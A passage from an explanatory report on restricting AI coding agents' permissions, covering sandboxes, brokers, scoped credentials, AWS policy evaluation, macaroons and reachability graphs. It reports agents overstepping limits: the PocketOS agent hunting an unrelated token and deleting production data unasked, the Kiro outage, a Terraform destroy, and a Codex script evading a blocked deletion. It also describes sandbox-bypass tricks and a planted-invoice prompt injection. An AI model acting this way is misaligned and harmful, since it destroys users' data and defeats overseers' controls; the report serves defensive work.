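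AppArmor, another Linux system, attaches a profile of permitted paths to each program. *TOMOYO Linux* (2026) dates this approach to 2006, before which mandatory controls relied on labels. AppArmor is convenient because administrators can write rules in the paths they already use, and a learning mode helps them build a profile. *SELint*, by contrast, describes SELinux as the hardest of the mainstream systems to understand and manage. Path profiles also suit files that programs often replace. Many editors save by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. The path stays the same, so the rule still applies, while a label-based rule works only if the new file receives the right label. However, a path profile must also control links and renames, which is a disadvantage.

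Either system could separate the compiler from the agent, but both need an administrator with control of the host's kernel, which Roy did not have. They also would not stop the agent from running the compiler and reading its output. Roy describes a recent system, ActPlane, that applies the agent's restrictions to every program the agent starts, so the compiler cannot read the protected files and the build fails. If an administrator exempts the compiler, the agent can use the exemption by running it. Roy found no system that prevents a process from gaining the compiler's permission this way.

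### A trusted broker

A broker is a separate program that holds the access the agent lacks and carries out a narrow set of requests. In Roy's design, the broker runs under a second user account, which owns the protected files. The agent can specify only which revision of the code to build. A person maintains the build recipe, and the broker filters its reply to the agent.

Protection then depends on the filter, which is hard to set. An error message may quote a line of a protected file, in which case returning the message exposes that text. If the broker returns only pass or fail, the agent cannot tell what to correct. Roy considers a broker the right choice when the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits. When the protected files are themselves under development, the broker removes most of the reason for using an agent.

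Commey's ZTAC applies the idea more widely by placing a broker between the agent and every file, program and network connection. Commey tested it with 74 scripted attacks. A tool allow-list let 66 succeed, and adding a sandbox for shell commands reduced that to 56. ZTAC let two succeed and held 14 for a reviewer. Both successful attacks sent a disguised secret to an approved destination. When Commey removed the step that classifies the resolved file, five more attacks succeeded, which is good evidence for resolving paths first.

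ZTAC added about 4 milliseconds to a request that did no work, but its restrictions were a larger drawback. The agent completed 43 of 46 single operations but only four of seven longer workflows, because ZTAC stops programs from starting other programs and restricts some common development steps. Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence, tested them on one small Python project, and did not connect an existing agent to ZTAC. As it stands, ZTAC also would not solve Roy's problem, because the programs it starts follow the same path rules as the agent. One of the three single operations that failed was a Python program trying to read its own configuration secrets.

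For the shop, a much smaller broker might be enough. It could accept a request to clear expired staging sessions, look up the matching files, and delete only those. The agent would not need permission to delete anything on the shared volume. This works only if the shop has recorded which sessions belong to staging.

### Leaving the disk out, or limiting what the agent can do to it

Often the simplest remedy is to leave the folder unmounted in the agent's environment, so that the agent cannot reach it by disguising its path. Anthropic does this in Cowork, which runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that can access nothing on the computer except the user's chosen workspace and a configuration folder. Roy could not do this because the compiler needed the files in the same container.

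If the agent needs a folder, Cowork can mount it as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without permission to delete. A read-only mount would let the shop's agent inspect old sessions without logging anyone out, though it would not keep the sessions' contents private. If a mount forbids only deletion, an agent can still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them. The shop could mount customer uploads read-only and give staging sessions their own writable folder.

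### Checks for a path rule

Joshi sets out several requirements for sandbox path rules but labels them as believed, not fully tested. Together with the failures that Commey and Roy describe, they suggest the following checks, which a team can run on harmless test files:

- **Other names.** Try the file through a symbolic link, a hard link, different capitals and every other place where its disk is mounted. The result should be the same each time. No allow rule should contain the target of a link, because whoever controls the link could then choose what the rule permits.
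- **Moves.** Try to rename, remove or replace the file and each directory above it. In an early version of ZTAC, a script could write a file in an ordinary folder and then give the folder a protected name.
- **Other routes.** Try the harness's file tools, the shell, a script, a hook, a tool server and the version history.
- **Changes after the check.** Replace the file or repoint a link between approval and use. The harness should refuse or ask again.
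- **Files that run later.** Check whether the agent can write editor tasks, hooks or other files that a developer's tools will run outside the sandbox. All eight of Commey's attacks of this kind succeeded against the allow-list with a command sandbox.
- **Files that do not exist yet.** Try to create the file, and try to move a prepared folder into its place.

The last check is easy to forget, and the rule behind it is hard to enforce because a missing file has no inode to compare and no label to read. The system must rely on the spelling of the file's path. ZTAC resolves the part of the path that exists, adds the rest as written, and ignores case when it compares the result with its rules. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox puts an empty read-only file at a missing path that it must protect and removes it when the command ends. If this placeholder stays behind, it can stop the user from creating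 the real file later. According to Anthropic, its standalone sandbox on Linux applies write permissions only to paths that already exist, so the operator has to create an allowed folder before the agent starts.

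## Scoped credentials and permissions

The agent's own computer enforces command and path rules. When the online shop's agent asks the cloud provider to delete a disk, the provider also checks the credential sent with the request. How much protection this check gives depends on the credential's scope, meaning the actions and resources it covers.

### The parts of a permission

A permission specifies who may take which action, on which resource and under what conditions. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* (identity and access management) gives an example with all four parts. An administrator, María, lets her colleague Zhang create user accounts only if each one carries a particular limit. When Zhang forgets to attach the limit, AWS rejects the request.

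Leaving out part of a permission makes it broader. If the shop's agent has a permission to delete files that names no resource, it can delete files on every disk in the account. Naming the shared volume is better but still lets the agent delete customers' uploads. To protect the uploads, the shop would have to name something smaller, such as the folder of staging sessions, and the storage service would have to support permissions at that level.

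### Roles, attributes and capabilities

A role is a named bundle of permissions, such as "staging engineer". Roles are easy to manage, but each one grants the same permissions for every task. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant" role, whose permissions should vary with the customer and the state of the ticket.

Attribute-based control allows or denies each request based on facts about the agent, the resource and the circumstances. The shop could permit deletion only on resources labelled "staging only". This suits agents better, provided the facts come from a source the agent does not control. If the model reports its own purpose, the decision depends on that report being accurate. A wrong label is just as harmful. Someone could easily label the shared volume "staging only", and the agent would then be allowed to delete it.

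Hardy's remedy, the capability, also suits agents. An agent that holds a capability for only one folder cannot act on any other folder. But a capability for an entire email service still permits too much. Surapani and colleagues also found no agent framework that uses capabilities all the way from user to tool. They recommend combining roles for broad entitlements, attributes for the circumstances of a call, and capabilities for the authority that agents pass to one another.

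### How AWS combines policies

Several policies usually apply to one request in a cloud account. Four of the main kinds in AWS are:

- an identity policy, which grants permissions to a user or role;
- a permissions boundary, which sets the most that the user or role can have;
- an organisation policy, which sets a limit for a whole account;
- a session policy, which limits one temporary session and which a program supplies when it asks for the session's credentials.

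Only the identity policy grants anything. In the simple case, AWS allows an action if all four policies allow it and none explicitly denies it:

effective permissions = (identity ∩ boundary ∩ organisation ∩ session) − explicit denials

Suppose the shop has set these policies for its agent:

| Policy | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Identity | Read sessions, delete sessions, read uploads, restart staging, create users |
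| Boundary | Read sessions, delete sessions, read uploads, restart staging |
| Organisation | Read sessions, delete sessions, restart staging, create users |
| Session | Read sessions, delete sessions, restart staging, restart production |
| Explicit denial | Delete sessions |

The four policies have three actions in common: reading sessions, deleting sessions and restarting staging. The explicit denial removes deletion, so the agent can only read sessions and restart staging. The session policy also lists restarting production, but this has no effect because the identity policy doesn't grant it. In one of AWS's examples, the boundary covers three services and the identity policy covers only a fourth, so they have no actions in common and the user can do nothing.

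Session policies are especially useful for agents because a harness can take on a role that a developer uses and request a session that covers only the current job, without anyone editing the role.

#### What the simple rule leaves out

A resource can have its own policy that lists who may use it. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, within one account AWS generally adds these permissions to those in the identity policy, so either policy can grant access on its own. If a resource's policy names a specific user or session, the permission takes effect even when the permissions boundary omits the action (AWS, 2025). For a named session, it also takes effect when the session policy omits the action. Organisation policies still apply, and an explicit denial in any policy overrides the permission.

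In María's company, a user named Nikhil could read a stored secret if the secret's own policy gave him access by name, even though his boundary does not mention secrets. He could not write to the company's log storage, even if the storage's policy allowed it, because his boundary explicitly denies access to the logs. The shop should explicitly deny anything its agent must never do, since leaving an action out of the boundary may not be enough.

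The formula also doesn't cover cross-account requests, which follow different rules, or the account's root user, which has full access by default.

### The dispute over Kiro

In December 2025, excessive permissions contributed to an outage at AWS, though Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about the cause. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without oversight, and it deleted and recreated an environment, interrupting a customer-facing system for 13 hours. The agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to review its changes. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, one of whom called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

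Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the disruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same disruption with the same misconfigured role. Amazon called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

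Both accounts describe access that was too broad. They differ on whether the agent was at all to blame, and Amazon's statement does not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but a person might not have chosen that repair. If the newspaper's account is correct, a role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the outage, whoever was at fault.

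### Tokens that anyone can narrow

A harness has to ask AWS for narrower session credentials, but the holder of a macaroon can make a narrower token without contacting the service that issued the original. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) describes a token that carries a list of conditions, called caveats, and a signature made from a chain of keyed hashes. A keyed hash turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, and the code does not reveal it.

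The shop's storage service could issue a macaroon, and the harness could then narrow it before giving it to the agent. The service starts with a secret key K and a random identifier:

- s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "staging sessions only")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

HMAC is a standard keyed hash. The service computes s₀ and gives it to the harness with the identifier. The harness hashes the first caveat with s₀ as the key to get s₁, then hashes the second with s₁ as the key to get s₂. It gives the agent the identifier, the two caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When the agent makes a request, the service recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s₂ and checks that the request meets both caveats.

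The agent could add a third caveat, such as a deadline, by using s₂ as the next key. It could not remove "read only", because that would require s₁, which s₂ does not reveal. Adding a looser caveat would not widen its access, since every caveat must hold. A macaroon with deadlines of 3 p.m. and 5 p.m. expires at 3 p.m. This guarantee covers only the token the agent was given, so the harness must keep the original somewhere the agent cannot read.

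A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that the user is still logged in. The proof may last only seconds, so the user can cut off the agent's access by logging out.

Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, and that service must be able to interpret every caveat. A caveat such as "only for repairing the login" is useless unless the service can identify which requests belong to that repair. *Macaroons* (Madden, 2024) also lists the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

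### Short lifetimes and credential proxies

Many agents still use long-lived keys. *Back to the Future*, from the US standards agency NIST, says that giving an agent such a key is often the fastest way to get it working. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. NIST recommends tokens that are short-lived, narrow in scope and valid only for a particular service.

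A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token, but it offers little protection against mistakes, because an agent can delete a disk in seconds. A token with far too much authority, like the Railway token in the next section, is dangerous as soon as it is issued. A token may also outlast its task or expire halfway through, as Surapani and colleagues point out.

Another way to protect a credential is to keep it in a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request to the proxy without the credential. The proxy checks the request, adds the credential, forwards it to the service and returns the reply. Project Navi, a company that responded to a NIST consultation, proposed a version for software development. It uses separate containers for the agent, the broker that checks its requests and the program that carries out privileged work.

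A proxy prevents the agent from leaking the credential, but not from misusing it. If the proxy adds the shop's cloud credential to every request, the agent can delete the shared volume without ever seeing the key, which makes the proxy a confused deputy. The proxy therefore needs its own rules about which operations and resources to allow, or a credential that is already narrow. Birgisson and colleagues list other drawbacks, including extra delay and the need to trust the proxy.

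### From user to agent to sub-agent

An agent often passes part of its task to another agent, known as a sub-agent. In a sound chain, authority can only shrink:

sub-agent's permissions ⊆ agent's permissions ⊆ user's permissions

A restriction can get lost when one agent delegates to another. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a sub-agent that handles finance, without saying that the task is limited to reading. The sub-agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment service accepts the request. The service can identify the calling program but can't check that the user only wanted a summary.

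The first agent could apply the restriction with a macaroon by adding "read only" to the token before passing it to the sub-agent. That works only if the sub-agent has no other credential for payments. Surapani and colleagues also propose stricter checks for riskier operations. An agent could use a narrow token for low-risk reads, the service would check both the agent and the user for riskier operations, and the user would approve each payment, deletion or deployment.

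The chain should also show who acted. Many people share their own passwords and keys with agents, and NIST warns that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Otherwise, if an agent deletes a disk from the shop's account, the log may show only the developer's name.

### Five places to cut privilege

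Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which a system can apply least privilege. The examples here are for the shop:

| Level | What to limit | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools visible | Which tools the agent can see | Offer no tool for managing cloud accounts |
| Call | Whether this step needs the tool | Refuse deletion while the agent is still finding the fault |
| Arguments | The object, recipient or amount | Accept only the staging sessions folder |
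| Data returned | How much output reaches the model | Show when sessions expire but hide their contents |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent receives | Let a log-reading sub-agent read logs and nothing else |

Cloud providers already offer some of this. AWS, Google and Microsoft let customers restrict an agent's tools or give it a limited role. But their permissions describe operations on services, not the task the user requested. (Some systems try to write permissions from the request itself, which a later section covers.)

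Tighter limits also block more legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of these controls should therefore report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

### How modest permissions add up

Permissions that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. An agent may be allowed to read a sensitive file and to send email, and a check applied to each call separately would permit both. An agent with access to someone's calendar, location and messages may infer a relationship that none of the three reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues consider limiting such combinations one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

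Permissions can also add up across identities. In AWS's example, an administrator named María lets Zhang create users. Zhang's permissions boundary prevents him from using the company's storage service, but he can create a user who has access to it. AWS acknowledges that María is in effect trusting Zhang with the storage.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to look for such combinations before anyone deploys the agents. The model arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top and its departments or environments below. For two actions on different resources, it calculates a distance:

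d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest part of the company that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. F is a weight from 1 to 2 that reflects how sensitive the resources are. If staging is at depth 1, two resources within staging are F × 1/8 apart. Only the whole company contains both a staging resource and a production resource, so they are F × 1/2 apart.

Parisel then draws an arrow from one agent to another if two conditions hold. The agents must have a point of contact, either a resource that the first can write to and the second can read, or a way to exchange messages. Their permissions must also span a distance of at least θ, a threshold the company chooses. When the contact is a shared resource, the span is the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write to and anything the second can read.

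At the shop, one agent might test software libraries and save them in the shared package cache. Another reads the cache and the production settings to build and deploy the production site. If the cache sits in its own branch of the tree and F is 1.5, the cache and the production settings are 0.75 apart. With θ set at 0.5, the model draws an arrow from the testing agent to the deployment agent. It then includes everything the deployment agent may do in the testing agent's "effective autonomy", even though the testing agent has no production permissions.

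The model is a screening tool, and Parisel illustrates it on a representative company rather than testing it on working agents. An arrow means that permissions could combine, not that one agent can command another. The result also depends on an accurate inventory. If the shop lists its shared cache as two separate items, one under staging and one under production, the model will not show that the cache connects them.

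### The state of the standards

Much of the current work builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one application to use another service on their behalf. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a common way to connect agents to tools and data, and it applies OAuth's roles to agents. An authorisation server issues tokens, the agent's software includes a token in each request it sends for the user, and the tool server accepts those requests.

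Successive versions have tightened these rules. The June 2025 revision of MCP requires the agent's software to specify which server each token is for, so that a malicious server cannot obtain tokens meant for another. The November 2025 revision lets users consent to extra scopes when they are needed, so there is less reason to request every scope at the start. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision requires the software to check the authorisation server's identity when the reply includes it. The revision also bars the software from reusing its client credentials with a different authorisation server.

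But a tool server can follow MCP without using any of this. Authorisation is optional in the June 2025 specification, and servers that run locally over standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, confirms that authorisation is still optional in the July 2026 revision. A local tool server may therefore hold a developer's long-lived key with its full scope.

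NIST and Surapani and colleagues discuss several specifications that extend OAuth or work alongside it:

| Specification | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| Rich Authorization Requests | A detailed description of the permission in place of a broad label such as "read files" |
| DPoP | Proof that the sender holds a matching key, so a stolen token is not enough |
| Token exchange | A way for one service to act for a user at another |
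| Transaction Tokens | The original authorisation, carried through a chain of people and agents |
| AuthZEN | A common way to ask an outside policy system for a decision |

Transaction Tokens are still under development. Even the more mature specifications leave the service to decide what the details of a permission mean. Surapani and colleagues note that no vocabulary for stating a task's purpose or limits has been widely adopted.

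NIST has begun work on how to use these standards together. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asked for comments on a possible demonstration project. Its questions included how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. The planned result was a practice guide with worked examples built from commercial products.

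Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, it still described the demonstration project as planned. The project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarizes the responses and invites further comments, but does not yet offer the guide. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".

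## When staging and production share storage, state or credentials

Even a correctly restricted credential can leave production exposed. The online shop could give its agent a credential that covers the staging application, the shared volume, the state file and the package cache, but gives no access to production servers. The production site also depends on the volume, state file and cache, so the agent could damage it without sending a request to a production server. To find these shared dependencies, a team needs a record of which resources depend on which.

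### Following the arrows

That record can take the form of a graph. Draw a point for each resource, and an arrow from r to s if changing r can change or destroy s. Let P be the set of resources the agent may change, and F the set it must never affect. A permission list usually checks only this:

P ∩ F = ∅

In words, no resource is in both sets. Safety requires more. Write Reach(P) for everything in P plus everything that can be reached from P by following arrows, however many steps that takes. The boundary is safe only if:

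Reach(P) ∩ F = ∅

At the shop, P contains the four resources that the credential covers. F also has four members: the production site, customers' sessions, customers' uploads and the production database. The two sets have nothing in common, so the shop passes the simple check. It fails the stricter one:

| Starting point | What a change there can affect | Forbidden resources reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
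| Staging application | The staging site | None |
| Shared volume | Staging sessions, customers' sessions, customers' uploads | Customers' sessions and uploads |
| State file | The staging and production servers, and through them both sites | Production site |
| Package cache | The next build of each site | Production site |

The agent can therefore affect three of the four forbidden resources, all except the production database.

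An arrow means only that damage is possible. For example, reading the shared volume changes nothing on it, so a more precise graph would have separate arrows for writing and deleting. An unnecessary arrow only causes a false alarm, but a missing one may go unnoticed, like an omission from a deny-list.

### Adding the credentials

So far P has been fixed, but each credential the agent can read enlarges it. The new permissions may let the agent read another credential, which enlarges P again. Write Pₙ for the permitted set after n rounds, and scope(c) for the resources that a credential c covers:

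- P₀ = P
- Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ together with scope(c), for every credential c that the agent can read with the access in Pₙ

The calculation ends when a round adds nothing, which must happen because the number of credentials is finite. The safety test then applies to the final set instead of the original P.

Suppose a settings file on the shop's staging server contains an old deployment token that grants access to the production settings and server. The production settings contain the database password. For simplicity, assume that access to a resource allows both reading and changing it.

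| Round | Credential the agent can read | What it adds to the permitted set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | None yet | Staging application, shared volume, state file, package cache |
| 1 | Deployment token, in a staging settings file | Production settings and production server |
| 2 | Database password, in the production settings | Production database |
| 3 | No new ones | Nothing |

All four forbidden resources are now within reach, although nobody wrote a rule giving the agent access to the database.

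Removing the token from the staging server would cancel both rounds and protect the database. It would not protect the other three resources, which the agent can affect without finding any credential. To protect those, the shop would have to limit the agent to the staging sessions on the volume and give staging its own state file and package cache.

An attacker could combine the two kinds of step by placing a hostile library in the package cache. The library would run on the production server, where it could read the database password. A cautious team therefore follows arrows and collects credentials in the same loop, and assumes the agent can read any place where it can get code to run.

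### The undecidable question and the easy one

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models how permissions spread through a computer system. It describes the system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. Commands edit the table by checking that certain rights are present, then adding or removing rights or creating or deleting rows and columns. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that did not have it.

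Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can determine for every system whether a right can leak. Their proof builds a table of rights that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The rights in the table encode the machine's memory, new rows extend that memory, and the right in question leaks exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that detected every leak could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

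The result is about all possible systems at once, but many particular systems are easy to analyse. The same paper shows that the question is decidable if each command makes only one change to the table. It is also decidable if no command can create rows or columns, though the calculation may then take impractically long.

The take-grant model has fixed rules in place of arbitrary commands. In *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (1977), Lipton and Snyder draw a graph whose arrows carry rights, two of which spread other rights. If x has "take" over y, x can copy any right that y has. If x has "grant" over y, x can give y any right that x has. Participants can also create new points and give up rights. When every point in the starting graph is an active participant, x can obtain a right over z that it lacks exactly when two conditions hold:

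- some participant y already has that right over z;
- a chain of take and grant arrows connects x to y, whichever way each arrow points.

The direction of the arrows does not matter because the theorem assumes that all participants cooperate. An algorithm can check both conditions in time proportional to the size of the graph.

An agent that reads a token in a file gains whatever rights the token carries, which is very like "take". The shop's calculation is simpler than the general take-grant question because only the agent acts. A program needs to examine each resource, arrow and credential only once, so even a company with a very large cloud account could run the calculation routinely.

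A real configuration is therefore still worth checking, despite the undecidability result. But the answer may not stay correct, because an agent that can create users and tokens, or edit the access policies, can change the graph while it works. A team can forbid those operations during a task, or count every right the agent could give itself as one it already has.

Drawing the graph is harder than searching it. A cloud provider's permission records show what each token covers, but not that someone has left a copy of the token in an unrelated file. They also may not show that deleting a disk deletes its backups. Both facts mattered in a deletion at a small software company in April 2026.

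### PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production data. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

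The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that a credential did not match. Without being asked, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single delete request, which erased the production database in nine seconds, according to Crane.

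The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

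PocketOS got its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a message of 27 April in which Crane relayed the news from Railway's chief executive. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the recovery was complete. Railway also began waiting 48 hours before carrying out deletions requested through its API, as it already did for deletions in its dashboard.

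#### What the token covered

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that every token is "effectively root". Railway's *Public API* lists four levels of access:

| Type | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Account token | Everything in the user's account, across all workspaces |
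| Workspace token | One workspace, with all its projects |
| Project token | One environment in one project |
| OAuth | Whatever the user has granted to an outside application |

Crane was wrong about environments because the token in the file was an account token, the broadest type. With that one credential, the agent could go from the staging files to everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make the choice of token clear and that the easiest option gave more access than the work needed.

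But Crane had a point about operations. In *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, Railway customer 0xsikipon reports that project tokens can create, update and delete volumes. If the web domains belonged to production, the narrowest suitable token was probably a production project token, and an agent that found it could presumably still have deleted the production volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains. Railway's OAuth permissions are more detailed, but Railway designed them for outside applications.

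Customers can also end up using broad tokens because the narrow ones don't support some operations. 0xsikipon could not rename a volume with a project token, apparently because the rename request does not specify an environment for Railway to check. The only workaround was to use a workspace or account token. Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access.

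Crane also objects that the API deleted the volume without a confirmation step. Railway's dashboard and command-line program have one, but a request sent straight to the API bypasses both. Several readers on Hacker News doubted that adding one to the API would have helped, because an agent trying to delete the volume would have confirmed the deletion. They thought the remedy was a token without permission to delete.

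#### What happened to the backups

Crane's main complaint about the backups is that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so a single deletion destroyed both. Abdelwahab says that customers can schedule their own backups and that Railway separately keeps "disaster backups" of everyone's data at another site. The delete request also applied to PocketOS's scheduled backups, which then appeared unavailable in the dashboard. The accounts agree on what Crane could see, but Crane did not know about the off-site copies. The graph has an arrow from the volume to the scheduled backups but none to the off-site ones.

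Customers had little reason to count on those copies. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API, lost a production database, and asked whether Railway had any backup at all (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. The off-site copies may not help with other kinds of loss. In a later support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a running database asked for the same rescue and was told that the case was very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume.

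#### Was the volume shared?

The evidence that staging and production shared a disk in the PocketOS case is weak. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the volume's identifier was shared between environments. A reader on Hacker News concluded from Crane's post that the volume was shared. But the agent mentioned sharing only as something it had failed to check, and a model's explanation after the event is not a record of what it did or why. Abdelwahab calls the disk a "production volume", and neither company says that staging used it.

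Railway's design suggests how the confusion could have arisen. A volume belongs to a whole project, while a volume instance is defined in Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* as a "volume in a specific environment". Staging and production can therefore each have an instance, presumably with its own data, under one volume identifier, and this is a normal arrangement. A support thread started by mattijsdp, *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, quotes Railway's documentation as saying that a request to create a volume puts an instance in every environment if no environment is specified.

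In version 5.6.1 of Railway's command-line program, a request to attach or detach a volume specifies an environment, but a request to delete one contains only the volume's identifier. Although the program lists volumes one environment at a time, the identifier it prints refers to the volume across the whole project. An agent could look up a volume in staging, copy the identifier correctly, and send a request that also deletes production's data.

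That leaves three possible explanations:

- **One disk.** Staging and production used the same disk. Neither company reports this, and it does not fit Railway's system of separate instances.
- **One identifier.** The environments had separate instances under a shared identifier, and the request deleted both. This fits the agent's explanation, Abdelwahab's description and the design of the software.
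- **Production's own volume.** Only production used the volume, and the agent mistook it for staging's.

A shared identifier seems the most likely explanation, but the published accounts do not confirm it. They do show that the volume held production data and that nobody had asked the agent to delete it. Looking up the volume before deleting it would have revealed the error if the agent had mistaken production's own volume for staging's. But if the environments shared an identifier, the lookup would have listed the volume under staging and seemed to confirm the agent's guess.

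### DataTalks.Club

Two months earlier, an agent had deleted the production systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. The shared resource was a state file, as it was at the online shop. The founder, Grigorev, describes the incident in a post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

Grigorev managed the course platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. In February 2026 he was moving the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS with Claude Code's help. Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate. He added the new site to the existing Terraform configuration anyway so that both could share one private network, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

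The deletion took about an hour on the evening of 26 February:

1. Grigorev had recently changed computers and had left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the production systems as if they did not exist and began creating them again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He asked Claude to find the duplicates and delete only those.
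3. Meanwhile he copied an archive of his Terraform folder from the old computer and told Claude about it. He did not notice Claude unpack the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one describing production.
4. Claude could not delete some of the duplicates individually and proposed using Terraform's destroy command, which deletes everything in the state file. This seemed sensible to Grigorev, and he let it run.

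The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and course results, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Its automatic snapshots disappeared too. Around midnight Grigorev bought a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a snapshot that he could not see in his account. Restoring it took 24 hours.

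Grigorev gave more detail in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission checks, so Terraform began creating resources before he finished reading the plan. The course platform's development and production environments shared a state file, so one command could delete both. He had also told Claude explicitly not to touch production.

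That instruction did not help, because the destroy command no longer applied to the same resources. It would have deleted the duplicates before Claude unpacked the archive, but afterwards it deleted the course platform. On the graph, replacing the state file added arrows to every production resource, so a reachability check could have been correct at half past ten and out of date by eleven. A team that checks its graph therefore needs to repeat the check whenever the state file changes, and preferably just before any command that deletes what the file lists.

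### Ordinary mistakes and unusual users

Many system administrators would call both deletions ordinary access errors. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* takes this view of the DataTalks.Club deletion, comparing Claude to a junior colleague given broad permissions in production. Grigorev blames the process that let Claude reach production, rather than Claude itself.

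People make the same mistakes. The customer who lost a database on 13 April said they had deleted the wrong volume themselves and did not mention an agent. Railway introduced the 48-hour delay in its dashboard in August 2025, and its *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) listed choosing the wrong environment as one reason customers needed the delay.

Abdelwahab argues that agents make such errors more likely because they work faster than people, take more steps and follow the user's request less closely. Abdelwahab adds that they often misjudge what a deletion would destroy, and that after a mistake they tend to carry on when a person would stop and ask for help. Abdelwahab gives no figures, and Railway had an interest in drawing attention to the agent, since its own API had carried out the deletion. But the PocketOS case supports part of the argument. An engineer repairing staging would be unlikely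 to search unrelated files for a token and then try it on a delete request. Grigorev's experience provides more mixed evidence. He told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file and then run the destroy command. But Claude's early advice to keep the projects separate would have prevented the loss.

A person and an agent with the same files and tokens can reach the same resources, but an engineer may work for years without opening the file that contains a forgotten token. An agent that runs into an obstacle can search the whole disk in seconds, so access errors that used to be harmless in practice become dangerous.

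Nobody knows how much agents increase the risk of these losses. The press covers a deletion because an agent did it, as in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, while the loss on 13 April was reported only in a support forum. There is also no count of the tasks in which an agent had similar access and did no damage.

Without that number, it is prudent to assume that an agent will find every credential it can read. Grigorev similarly thinks an agent working in development should have no route to production, partly because of a post he described to Rootly. In the post, Codex was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a script that did the same thing. The story is second-hand. Grigorev's new project has its own Terraform configuration, but it still shares an AWS account with the course platform because he considers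 separate accounts too much work for one person.

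## When isolated agents share a service or an approved destination

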